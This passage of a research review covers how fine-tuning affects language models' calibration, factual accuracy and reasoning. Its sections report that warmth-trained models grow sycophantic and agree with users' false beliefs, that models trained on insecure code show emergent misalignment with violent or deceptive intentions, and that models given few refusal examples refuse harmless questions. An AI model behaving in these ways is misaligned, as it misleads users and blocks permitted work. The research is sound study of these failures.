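The group is eight responses to the same question, and its share of right answers is a steadier target than a single success or failure. On the five maths sets, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. Separating the tokens clearly helped, since using the same reward without the separation lowered accuracy to 57.3% and raised ECE to 0.258.

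It is less clear how much accuracy RLCR gives up. Plain GRPO got 60.4% in its usual format, but 57.4% when the model also had to state its confidence, only 0.9 points above RLCR. Some of the apparent loss may come from the format.

Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO's reward doesn't make honesty optimal, because it uses the absolute error where RLCR uses the squared error. Suppose a model gets a question right 70% of the time, can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and trains with λ at 0.5. R is then 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones, and the best confidence to state is 85%. With λ at 1, the best confidence would be an honest 70%. That version had a higher ECE in the experiments, at 0.209, so the theory evidently doesn't fully predict the results of training.

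The theoretical disagreement may be smaller than the word "conflict" suggests. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the RLCR and DCPO analyses both conclude that the best possible model is calibrated and loses no accuracy. A conflict between gradients affects how training approaches that model, and a short training run may stop well before reaching it.

Lee and Lee's comparison in *RL-ARC* (2026) suggests that the downside varies a lot between models. They trained three models on maths with RLVR and with RLCR, and also tested them on factual questions and other kinds of reasoning.

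| Model | Test | Accuracy, RLVR → RLCR | ECE, RLVR → RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths | 56.9% → 54.8% | 0.40 → 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Other | 47.6% → 46.0% | 0.50 → 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | Maths | 66.6% → 66.0% | 0.32 → 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | Other | 47.2% → 51.0% | 0.48 → 0.22 |
| Llama-8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | Maths | 59.5% → 52.1% | 0.35 → 0.29 |
| Llama-8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | Other | 40.5% → 42.1% | 0.53 → 0.28 |

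RLCR lowered maths accuracy by 0.6 to 7.4 points, but outside the training subject it was more accurate than RLVR for two of the three models. Lee and Lee's method also has the model rate its confidence in its reasoning, and penalises high confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. It recovered more than half of the lost maths accuracy for Llama and most of it for Qwen2.5, with lower calibration error in every row of the results. These results are hard to reconcile with a fixed trade-off between accuracy and calibration.

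### Stuck on a few high numbers

A reward can only reinforce what the model actually writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three released models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, and that wrong answers also came mostly with high values. They show that the training signal for each value is proportional to how often the model states it:

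change in the logit of value i ∝ πᵢ · (uᵢ − u̅)

Here πᵢ is the probability of stating value i, uᵢ is the expected reward for stating it, and u̅ is the average expected reward over all values. If the model states 40% once in a hundred responses, the push towards 40% is only a hundredth of the difference in reward, even when 40% is the right figure.

In one study, training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered its ECE but didn't raise its AUROC. The model had shifted between a few common confidence values until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy, without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Between an easier and a harder set of maths problems, its accuracy dropped by 39% but its average stated confidence dropped by only 10%. However, Ma and colleagues found that RLCR raised the same model's AUROC from 0.61 to 0.75, so this failure isn't inevitable.

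Wang and colleagues add a round of SFT before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and assign each response a confidence based on whether it was correct and how often the model got that question right. They then balance the data so that every level of confidence is equally common. The model learns to give low confidence from its wrong responses, but it learns reasoning only from the correct ones. Across five confidence-scoring methods, this improved calibration and the separation of right answers from wrong ones. Fan and colleagues reserve two tokens and use the relative probability of one over the other as the confidence, instead of having the model write a number. They train this probability directly, and it can take any value between 0 and 1.

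### Lost facts and invented ones

Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with random identifiers looks like a serious problem for the guessing view. Their model learned up to a million unfamiliar facts and forgot hardly anything about real places. If training a model to answer beyond its knowledge teaches it to make things up, a million such examples should have done more damage.

But the experiment measured only whether the model could still recall facts it had recalled before. Schulman's argument is about questions the model can't answer, and a model can invent birthdays for obscure chemists while still placing Milan in Italy. Kang and colleagues' models showed this pattern, answering familiar questions mostly correctly and guessing blindly on the rest. The experiment does rule out a stronger version of the guessing view, in which the model also starts guessing about facts it can reliably recall.

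The timing probably differs too. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, errors grew late in training, as the model memorised unknown facts. A model learns to guess blindly while it still can't fit those facts individually, so the habit should appear earlier. Stopping training early might therefore preserve the facts the model already knew without removing the guessing.

Relabelling unknown examples "I don't know" should help with both kinds of error, although a model can learn to abstain too often. Self-distillation probably helps only with errors on facts the model had already learned, such as where Milan is, because it keeps the model close to a teacher that retains those facts. The teacher has seen only examples that give an answer, so self-distillation doesn't train the model to decline questions about facts it never learned, such as details about an unfamiliar chemist.

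## Whether the harm comes from what is taught or from how it is taught

The three explanations all attribute the harm to how developers train a model, whether through the loss they use, the facts in their examples or the answers they reward. Under these explanations, it matters little whether the trait being taught is politeness or bluntness. But if some traits do harm by themselves, better data and a better loss can remove only part of the harm, and a developer may have to settle for less of the trait.

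### Warm models make more mistakes

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, to sound warmer. They had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 responses from about 1,600 real ChatGPT conversations with more empathy and validation, instructing it to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then trained the models on the rewritten responses with SFT.

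The measure of warmth compared the probability that a small language model gave to each response after phrases such as "My friend said" with the probability it gave after phrases such as "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply for two epochs and then levelled off, so the models were tested after two epochs.

The warm models gave more wrong answers on all four sets of test questions. Errors rose by 4.9 percentage points on TriviaQA, 5.4 on questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation, 8.4 on TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions) and 8.6 on medical questions. The average rise was 7.43 points after adjusting for task and model. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, so this is a large increase, about 60% in relative terms. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes particular models and conditions.)

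The gap also depended on what else the user wrote:

| What the user adds to the question | Extra wrong answers from warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Deference to the model | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A wrong belief | 11 points |
| A wrong belief and an emotional cue | 12.1 points |

Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the models learn an association from human writing, in which people often soften hard truths to keep a relationship pleasant. A model that learns to write warmly would then also produce the agreement that tends to come with warmth. This explanation fits the results for sad users and wrong beliefs. It fits the rise in TriviaQA errors less well, because a user who asks a trivia question without stating a belief gives the model nothing to agree with.

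The models' knowledge seems mostly intact. Scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, barely changed, except that the 8-billion-parameter Llama lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A developer who checked only those two tests would have noticed nothing wrong with the other four models. The MMLU scores aren't perfectly comparable with the trivia and medical results, though, because on MMLU the models picked one of four options with little randomness in the sampling, whereas the trivia and medical answers were free text sampled with much more.

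### What the cold control rules out

Any fine-tuning can do damage, so Ibrahim and colleagues repeated the training on three of the models, using the same conversations in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 percentage points higher and 13 points lower. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the comparisons.

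None of the three explanations easily accounts for this result. The warm and cold responses contain the same facts, so if the overwriting view is right, both should cause the same forgetting. They answer the same questions, so they should encourage guessing equally. Neither version involved preference optimisation.

Response length doesn't explain the gap either. Warm responses were shorter on average (734 characters against 877), but adjusting for length only lowers the effect from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

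The control is imperfect. GPT-4o's cold version was trained at a lower learning rate than its warm version, which may explain part of the difference for that model. For the two open models, the warm and cold versions used identical settings. Warm and cold text may also differ in ways other than warmth, as Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge. Cold, concise answers might be closer to how these models already write. If so, warm training would have changed the models more, and the larger change could have caused the harm.

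Another of their experiments makes it hard to attribute all the harm to distance. They gave three original models the warmth instructions in a system prompt, without any training. Accuracy still fell, by up to 14 points for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen and up to 12 for the larger Llama when the user stated a wrong belief. The losses were smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning. But a prompt changes no weights, so forgetting can't explain these losses, and at least part of the harm must come from warmth itself.

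These results measure only false answers. Ibrahim and colleagues excluded responses in which a model declined to answer, except on the disinformation questions, where declining counted as correct. The error rates therefore don't show whether warm models had become less likely to admit ignorance or more confident in their mistakes.

### The safety tax

The evidence on refusals points the other way. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Training a model to reason this way tends to weaken its refusals, so developers often add safety training afterwards. The researchers fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, for five epochs on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals.

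The study compared two kinds of refusal. In the short kind, every example has the same brief thought followed by an immediate refusal. The reasoned kind, from the SafeChain dataset, has a long chain of thought before the refusal. Reasoning accuracy is the average over competition maths, general maths and graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers to harmful requests |
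|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on short refusals roughly halved the model's accuracy and left it worse at reasoning than the ordinary Qwen model it came from. None of the training examples contained a maths problem, but each one showed the model thinking briefly and then stopping, which works poorly for competition maths.

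The two kinds of refusal are hard to compare fairly, because training on the reasoned refusals also left the model giving far more harmful answers. One could read the table as showing only that greater safety comes with a greater loss of reasoning ability.

Results for two other reasoning models suggest that the loss of accuracy can vary. Training on reasoned refusals lowered the accuracy of a model called LIMO on the science questions from 49.5% to 41.4% without making it safer, as its share of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. A DeepSeek model of the same size lost only 1 point, or two questions out of 198, while its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. The reasoned refusals had come from a larger DeepSeek model, and Huang, Hu and colleagues conjecture that training text close to a model's own writing does less damage.

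### The same refusals in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested that idea directly in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They gave the target model the reasoning and answer from each refusal and asked it to express them in its own words. If the rewritten text was too long or commented on the task, they kept the original. They then fine-tuned the model on the resulting data with the usual SFT loss.

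Training on text in the model's own style might help because such text contains more tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. In SFT, as in pretraining, these tokens produce smaller gradients. For example, the gradient on the target token's logit is a ninth as large when the token has probability 0.9 as when it has probability 0.1. Training on such text should therefore change the model less.

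The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 and three sets of refusals. Before fine-tuning, the model had a reasoning accuracy of 57.8% and gave harmful answers to 55.1% of requests.

| Refusal data | Reasoning accuracy, original → rewritten | Harmful answers, original → rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% → 48.7% | 1.2% → 1.9% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% → 42.3% | 40.0% → 39.9% |
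| STAR-1 | 40.7% → 44.1% | 17.1% → 4.8% |

DirectRefusal is the set of short refusals from Huang, Hu and colleagues. Rewriting these refusals recovered 30 of the 39 points that the model had lost with the originals, and the model refused almost as reliably. A 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, falling from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original refusals but only to 60.1% with the rewritten ones.

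However, the gain on STAR-1 was only 3.4 points. STAR-1 already has proper reasoning about safety policies, whereas the examples in DirectRefusal all share one short thought and those in R1-ACT follow a fixed three-step structure. Rewriting these two datasets changes the wording but also breaks up a rigid template, and much of the benefit may come from breaking up the template.

Xie and colleagues attribute the loss to distribution shift, meaning how far the model's outputs move from what it wrote before fine-tuning. They measured how closely the fine-tuned model's answers to maths problems matched the original model's in wording and meaning. With 600 training examples, raising the share of rewritten ones from none to all made the answers more like the original model's and raised accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%. Using more of the original refusals had the opposite effect.

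The correlation between the shift and the loss of maths ability is partly circular as evidence about the cause. The shift was measured on maths answers, and a model that can no longer do maths will naturally write different answers from one that can, whatever caused the loss. The stronger evidence is that changing only the refusal text changed the accuracy so much.

A smaller experiment suggests that the tax can disappear. When Xie and colleagues trained only a LoRA adapter on rewritten refusals, reasoning accuracy was 59.2%, slightly above the untouched model's, and 98.7% of responses on three safety tests were safe. The matching run with original refusals can't be used for comparison because its scores on the safety tests were identical to the untouched model's, so the training evidently had no effect.

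### Ten examples

Xie and colleagues argue that a small amount of safety training is enough because the model already has the knowledge it needs to recognise a harmful request, and the training mainly activates it. When they fine-tuned on just ten refusals, the share of safe responses rose from 38% to between 88% and 98%, depending on which dataset the ten came from. With the full datasets of about 1,000 examples, it was 98% to 99%.

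If ten examples are enough, most of the other 990 add little safety, though they can still do damage. But a model trained on only ten examples also refuses harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, and it needs more varied examples to learn when not to refuse. The original model never refused these questions needlessly. After training on ten examples, it handled 30% to 52% of them properly. After training on the full R1-ACT dataset, which includes harmless requests as well as harmful ones, it handled 81% properly, compared with 44% after training on ten R1-ACT examples that were all harmful.

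Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, approach the tax from the side of the training algorithm. They mix safety data with reasoning problems and compare the two gradients at every step. To a first approximation, the reasoning performance lost in one step is

loss ≈ −η ⟨g_s, g_r⟩

where η is the learning rate, and g_s and g_r are the gradients of the safety loss and the reasoning loss. If the inner product is negative, the two goals conflict, and the method removes the part of the safety gradient that works against reasoning:

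corrected g_s = g_s − ( ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖² ) g_r

If both gradients have length 1 and their inner product is −0.6, the corrected safety gradient has length 0.8, so most of the safety training signal remains. Sun and colleagues report better safety with no loss of general reasoning in models of 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. Their method also uses reinforcement learning with several separate safety rewards, so the projection may not explain all of the improvement. The method protects only the abilities that the reasoning problems exercise, so a model could stay good at maths but get worse at trivia.

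### Why on-policy training forgets less

When a model rewrites refusals, the resulting data is close to on-policy but not fully so, because the model is paraphrasing another writer's ideas. Reinforcement learning uses on-policy data, since the model trains on responses it has just generated.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with SFT on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, using maths, chemistry and tool-use tasks. For maths and chemistry, the SFT examples were correct solutions from DeepSeek R1 or GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning used the GRPO algorithm with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with each method, varying the settings, to compare models with equal accuracy on the new task. They measured forgetting by the average score on six older tests, including MMLU and TruthfulQA.

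The models trained by reinforcement learning improved on the new task while their scores on older tasks hardly changed. The models trained by SFT reached similar accuracy on the new task only by losing older abilities. The difference was largest for maths, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp drop on other tasks.

To find out why, the researchers built a much simpler task. A small network is given a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so for a 4, every even digit counts as correct. Suppose that for this 4 the network starts by giving each even digit a probability of 0.18 and each odd digit 0.02. It can reach perfect accuracy by moving to 0.2 on each even digit, at a KL divergence of 0.11 from where it started, or by always answering 0, at a divergence of 1.71.

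Reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the original network. It samples the network's own answers and reinforces the correct ones, which keeps their relative proportions roughly as they were. SFT trains the network to match whatever labels it is given, so if the labels mark every even digit as 0, the network has to change much more to reach the same score. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward reaches the perfect solution closest to the original network, but only under conditions that neural networks don't generally satisfy.

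The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting on the digit task and 71% for the language models. The size of the change in the weights explained only 34% to 58% on the digit task, depending on the measure used.

If forgetting depends on how far training moves a model from its starting point, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with the right labels should cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning. The small network forgot even less with SFT than with reinforcement learning when its labels came from the perfect solution closest to the original network. SFT on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning.

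Reinforcement learning also differs from SFT in that it pushes down wrong answers. The researchers separated this from the source of the data by testing four methods on the chemistry questions:

| Training method | Source of responses | Pushes down wrong answers? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model itself | Yes | Low |
| Reinforcing correct answers only | The model itself | No | Low |
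| SimPO | Other models | Yes | High |
| SFT | Other models | No | High |

SimPO, a preference optimisation method similar to DPO, caused about as much forgetting as SFT, so lowering the probability of wrong answers evidently wasn't what protected the older abilities.

But GRPO also made the confidence of Ma and colleagues' maths model less predictive of its errors, so less forgetting doesn't mean better calibration. An average score across six tests also can't show whether a model has started to invent facts.

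### On-policy training from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and there is no simple automatic check for whether a response is kind or tactful. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, get on-policy data from example responses instead. The model plays two roles. As the student, it sees only the question x. As the teacher, it also sees an example response c. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's:

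loss = KL( π(·|x) ‖ π(·|x, c) )

The teacher isn't frozen, as it was in Kaplan and colleagues' version. Its weights are a running average of the student's, so it improves as the student does. (In practice, swapping the two distributions in the formula worked better.)

The method depends on the teacher being both good and close to the original model. On the tool-use task, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 42% of problems without an example and 100% when shown one. All 50 of the chains of thought examined contained valid reasoning, so the model wasn't just copying the example. With the example in view, its KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after SFT on the same examples.

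The model reached higher accuracy in chemistry, tool use and medical reasoning with self-distillation than with SFT, with no significant loss on the six older tests. When it learned the three skills one after another, it kept the earlier ones under self-distillation but lost them under SFT as soon as training moved on to the next one.

Olmo 3 Think is a reasoning model that writes long chains of thought, but the medical examples contained no reasoning. After SFT on them, its accuracy on medical questions fell from 31.2% to 23.5% and its responses shrank by 29%. After self-distillation on the same examples, accuracy rose to 43.7% and responses shrank by only 9%. The damage from SFT looks a lot like the damage from short refusals, with medical questions in place of harmful requests.

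New facts are the harder test, because on the overwriting view they are what makes SFT harmful. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which were new to the model. After self-distillation, the model answered 89% of direct questions and 98% of indirect ones fully correctly, compared with 80% of each after SFT. So on-policy training can teach new facts, but forgetting was measured after training on the skill tasks, not after training on these facts.

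Training on the teacher's answers instead of the student's worked better than ordinary SFT but not as well as the full method, so a good teacher isn't enough by itself. That comparison measured performance on the new task, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction in forgetting comes from the student writing its own text.

The method takes about four times as long as SFT and depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. A 3-billion-parameter model did worse with it than with SFT, while a 14-billion-parameter model did seven points better. The method also works poorly for large changes in behaviour, such as turning an ordinary model into one that reasons at length.

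One side effect is itself a small hallucination. The teacher sometimes begins an answer with "Based on the text...", and the student learns to do the same, although it has been given no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss fixed the problem, though the paper calls this a heuristic.

### Stopping before the damage

SFT runs also often last longer than they need to. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues found that SFT in most cases gained nothing after one epoch, whereas the refusal experiments used five. If a model learns the wanted behaviour before it loses other things, stopping in between would be the easiest remedy.

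Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for such a gap in a different kind of harm, emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to express violent or deceptive intentions on unrelated subjects. They trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on 5,400 coding examples. They also trained a copy of each model on secure code and counted only the difference between the two, which excludes any harm caused by training on code regardless of its content.

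Only two of the open models became misaligned consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Across all the open models, seven training runs produced misalignment. In five of them, an earlier checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the coding task and showed no significant misalignment. OpenAI doesn't give users such checkpoints for GPT-4o, so the researchers instead cut that model's learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

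Schreiber and Goldstein also measured accuracy on TruthfulQA, which is closer to hallucination than misalignment is. Accuracy fell significantly in 13 runs, and in 11 of them an earlier checkpoint had learned nearly all of the task without the drop.

That figure probably overstates how well early stopping works. Each run lasted 43 steps, and in five of the 11 cases the last safe checkpoint came at step 36 or later. A checkpoint counted as safe if its difference from the secure-code copy wasn't statistically significant, so some of these models may have been getting worse throughout the run, with the difference becoming significant only at the end. In the two remaining runs, TruthfulQA accuracy fell before the model had learned even 6% of the task, so there was no useful point at which to stop.

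The content of the training also mattered. When reckless medical advice replaced code as the training data, all 12 models became misaligned, and no checkpoint avoided this while keeping 90% of task performance. This is unsurprising because the alignment test includes questions about harm and safety, and reckless medical advice is itself harmful. Early stopping can remove misalignment only when it is a side effect of the training rather than part of the behaviour being taught.

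Warmth may be a case like that. The accuracy losses were already there at two epochs, when warmth had only just levelled off. The main comparison doesn't include earlier checkpoints, so the models may have been fairly warm and still accurate at some earlier point, but the system-prompt result makes that doubtful. Stopping early looks more promising for factual forgetting, because the errors Gekhman and colleagues found came late in training, as did most of the damage in the ten-epoch DPO test.

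### Small changes can still spill over

Early stopping and low learning rates both keep the weights close to where they started. Kaplan and colleagues showed, using weight penalties, that keeping the weights close may not be enough to protect what the model already knows. Something similar has now been proved for simpler models.

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, use the term "spillover" for any change in a model's outputs on inputs that fine-tuning wasn't meant to affect. They prove a lower bound on it for models trained with a squared-error loss on a few examples. Up to a constant factor,

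spillover ≥ ( γ ‖r‖ / σ )²

Here ‖r‖ is the size of the correction that the training examples require, and σ is the most that a weight change of a given size can move the outputs on those examples. Weight changes that fit the examples can also move the outputs on other inputs, and the overlap γ measures how much they do. If γ is above zero, some spillover is inevitable.

The simplest case is a model that multiplies its input by a list of weights and adds up the results. If the training input has length 1 and its output needs to rise by 1, the smallest weight change that does this has length 1. This change also raises the output for another input of length 1, at 60 degrees to the first, by 0.5. If both inputs are ten times as long, a weight change one tenth the size is enough, but it still raises the other output by 0.5.

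Awasthi and colleagues confirmed in experiments on linear and simple non-linear models that spillover follows this overlap, even with a penalty on weight change. How similar two inputs looked predicted spillover poorly. The experiments didn't include language models, and the bound gets weaker as the number of training examples grows, so it is more useful for a run on ten refusals than for one on thousands of conversations. Spillover can also be helpful, as it was when cold training improved the larger Llama's answers.

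Overlap also helps explain a case that KL divergence alone can't. Kaplan and colleagues' model learned invented places equally well whether they had city-like names or random identifiers, so its outputs on the new task presumably shifted about as much in both cases. Yet only training with the city-like names did much damage to its knowledge of real places. KL divergence on the new task seems to predict this damage well when the training datasets are similar in kind, but poorly when they differ greatly in how much they overlap with what the model already knows.

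### How far each answer holds

For reasoning ability, how a model is taught matters more than what it is taught. Training on the same refusals lowered a model's score by 39 points in one wording and 9 in another, and training with a LoRA add-on caused no measurable drop. So it is hard to argue that refusing harmful requests is what makes a model bad at maths. But these studies measured reasoning, and nobody has shown that rewritten refusals also prevent invented facts or overconfidence.

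Warmth itself causes some of the harm, because a prompt for warmth can produce the harm without fine-tuning. It is unclear how much warmth contributes. Fine-tuning led to larger losses than the prompt did, and the difference could come from a stronger trait, from training on GPT-4o's wording, or from two epochs being too many.

The case of warmth also suggests that on-policy training, though it prevents unnecessary changes, can't help when the teacher itself makes the error. In self-distillation, the student learns to match a teacher that has an example in its prompt. If the example is a warm response, and a warm prompt makes the teacher more likely to agree with false beliefs, the student will learn that as well. It might keep its ability in maths and chemistry but still agree when a sad user says the Earth is flat.

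None of these studies varies the trait, the source of the data and the number of epochs together, so they cannot separate the effects of the three. An experiment that did could fine-tune the same model separately for warmth, coldness and refusal, using three sources of data for each: responses from another model, the same responses rewritten in the target model's own words, and responses the target model generates during training. Saving checkpoints from the first half-epoch onwards in each of the nine runs would show the effect of the number of epochs.

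A fair comparison would use checkpoints at which a trait is equally strong, since a method that teaches less warmth will do less harm. The tests would need to cover wrong answers, confident errors and abstention, on questions with and without a user's false belief. If warm models still made more mistakes than cold ones even when trained on their own responses with early stopping, the remaining gap would be due to warmth itself.

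## Whether aligned models lose their sense of uncertainty or only misreport it

An aligned model that assigns a probability of 0.97 to a false answer may still contain some sign elsewhere in its computation that the answer is doubtful. If so, a better method of measuring its confidence could recover that sign without retraining. But if alignment has erased the internal difference between learned facts and guesses, no such method will work, and the training has to change.

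A high expected calibration error (ECE) can occur whether an aligned model has lost its sense of uncertainty or only misreports it. A more useful test is whether some signal in the aligned model still ranks right answers above wrong ones, and whether it does so as well as in the base model.

### Training or the chat format

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave each instruction-tuned model the same MMLU questions twice, once with the plain prompt they used for its base version and once as a chat, to separate the effect of training from that of the chat format. The table shows ECE.

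| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, instruction tuning raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 percentage points, and the chat format raised it by another 2.7. ECE rose more in the smaller model of each family.

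The researchers also asked the models directly for their confidence, using P(True), percentages and verbal phrases. The instruction-tuned models were worse calibrated than their base versions in all 18 combinations of model and method. The chat format had a less consistent effect here, lowering the ECE of P(True) for three of the six models.

### The same answer in the user's message

In a second experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question with a proposed answer and asked how confident it was that the answer was right. The answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just given it, or in the user's message. The models were much more confident when the answer looked like their own.

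| How the model gives its confidence | Extra confidence in its "own" answer | Extra ECE |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 0.098 |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 0.179 |
| Verbal phrase | 26.8 points | 0.261 |

Presenting the answer as the user's lowers ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average and requires only a second prompt. The effect also appeared on school maths, common misconceptions and MMLU questions without listed options. In OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the difference in ECE was 0.08 to 0.11. A tendency to agree with the user would have produced the opposite result. The researchers suggest that the assistant's turn normally contains the answer the model found most likely, so an answer's presence there raises the model's confidence in it.

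However, the "own" answers were mostly not the model's own, because the experiment put all four options in the assistant's turn, one at a time, including those the model would never have chosen. Any drop in confidence also had a good chance of looking like an improvement, because confidence was too high in both conditions. Only one of the four options is right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%, but the average totals were between 198% and 315% for answers in the assistant's turn and between 135% and 243% for answers in the user's message.

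The experiment shows that the same model, with the same weights, can assign very different confidence to the same answer depending on whether it is presented as the user's or the model's own, so part of the overconfidence comes from how the model reports its confidence. There is less evidence that changing the speaker helps separate right answers from wrong ones, because confidence in the two generally differed little. The clearest exception was a cluster of wrong options that received almost no confidence as the user's answers but up to 60% as the model's own.

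### What the studies of 2023 and 2024 found

Several earlier studies reached conflicting conclusions about how alignment affects calibration. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, followed a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. They measured its calibration at predicting ordinary text, naming people and things in Wikipedia passages, and answering MMLU questions. Instruction tuning worsened calibration, generally more so with longer training, though LoRA greatly reduced the damage. Alpaca's synthetic examples worsened calibration more than OpenAssistant's human-written ones, which the researchers attribute to Alpaca's lack of variety.

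Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from preferences did no significant further harm to calibration. But they ran that stage with LoRA, which they had found to protect calibration, and started from a model that three epochs of training on Alpaca had already made overconfident. Their result is therefore weak evidence that preference training is harmless in general.

Later work upheld the finding about instruction tuning, but the finding about preference training holds at most for some methods. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the successive stages of an openly released assistant built on Llama 3.1 8B. On medical exam questions, its ECE rose from 0.149 after SFT to 0.251 after DPO, and was 0.252 after RLVR, so DPO clearly harmed calibration there. PPO, the method in the 2023 study, may do less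 harm, since Leng and colleagues found that ordinary PPO often left calibration no worse than SFT had.

He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, separated uncertainty about the answer from preference for a format:

P(response) = P(answer | format) × P(format)

Suppose a base model has a 40% chance of starting its response with an option letter, and when it does, it picks B 70% of the time. Its probability for B is then only 0.28, which looks underconfident, although its confidence in B relative to the other options is 0.7. A few worked examples in the prompt raise the chance of starting with a letter to close to 1, and base models are then well calibrated. Aligned models already tend to start with a letter, and worked examples did little to reduce their overconfidence.

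To test whether training could change the answer format alone, He et al. fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model to judge whether two questions were duplicates. The model answered in the form "(A)", so the opening bracket was part of the format and the letter was the answer. Training on only the bracket left the model about as well calibrated on MMLU as the base model given worked examples. Training on the letter, with or without the bracket, made it overconfident on MMLU too, even though MMLU doesn't involve judging duplicate questions.

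This suggests that alignment changes the answer probabilities as well as the way the model presents them. In a later workshop abstract, He and colleagues name this change as one reason for the overconfidence. Changed probabilities can still rank answers correctly, though. The experiment also doesn't lead directly to a training method, because ordinary prose has no single token that carries the format.

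*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that the confidence aligned models state is often better calibrated than their answer probabilities. Many of the models were closed and gave no token probabilities, so the researchers estimated answer probabilities by sampling ten answers and taking the share that agreed with the most common one. For ChatGPT on TriviaQA, this estimate had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.140, compared with 0.068 for stated confidence. On science questions, stated confidence reduced ECE only from 0.256 to 0.234, but asking for four guesses with a probability for each reduced it to 0.065.

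Calibration mostly improved without a similar improvement in ranking. Tian and colleagues measured ranking as a model's accuracy on the questions where it is most confident, averaged over every possible cut-off. ChatGPT's score changed little on TriviaQA (0.869 to 0.879) and the science questions (0.752 to 0.744), but rose from 0.418 to 0.545 on TruthfulQA. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 assistant on TriviaQA, ECE fell by half, but the ranking score also fell, from 0.865 to 0.793.

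Stated confidence is not always better calibrated than answer probabilities. On MMLU, Luo and colleagues got an ECE of 0.162 from the answer probabilities of a 34-billion-parameter Yi model and 0.272 from its stated confidence. For Llama 3 70B, stated confidence was slightly better, at 0.112 against 0.129. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that stated percentages did much worse than answer probabilities. The studies used different models and also compared stated confidence with different quantities, either agreement among sampled free-text answers or the probability of an option letter.

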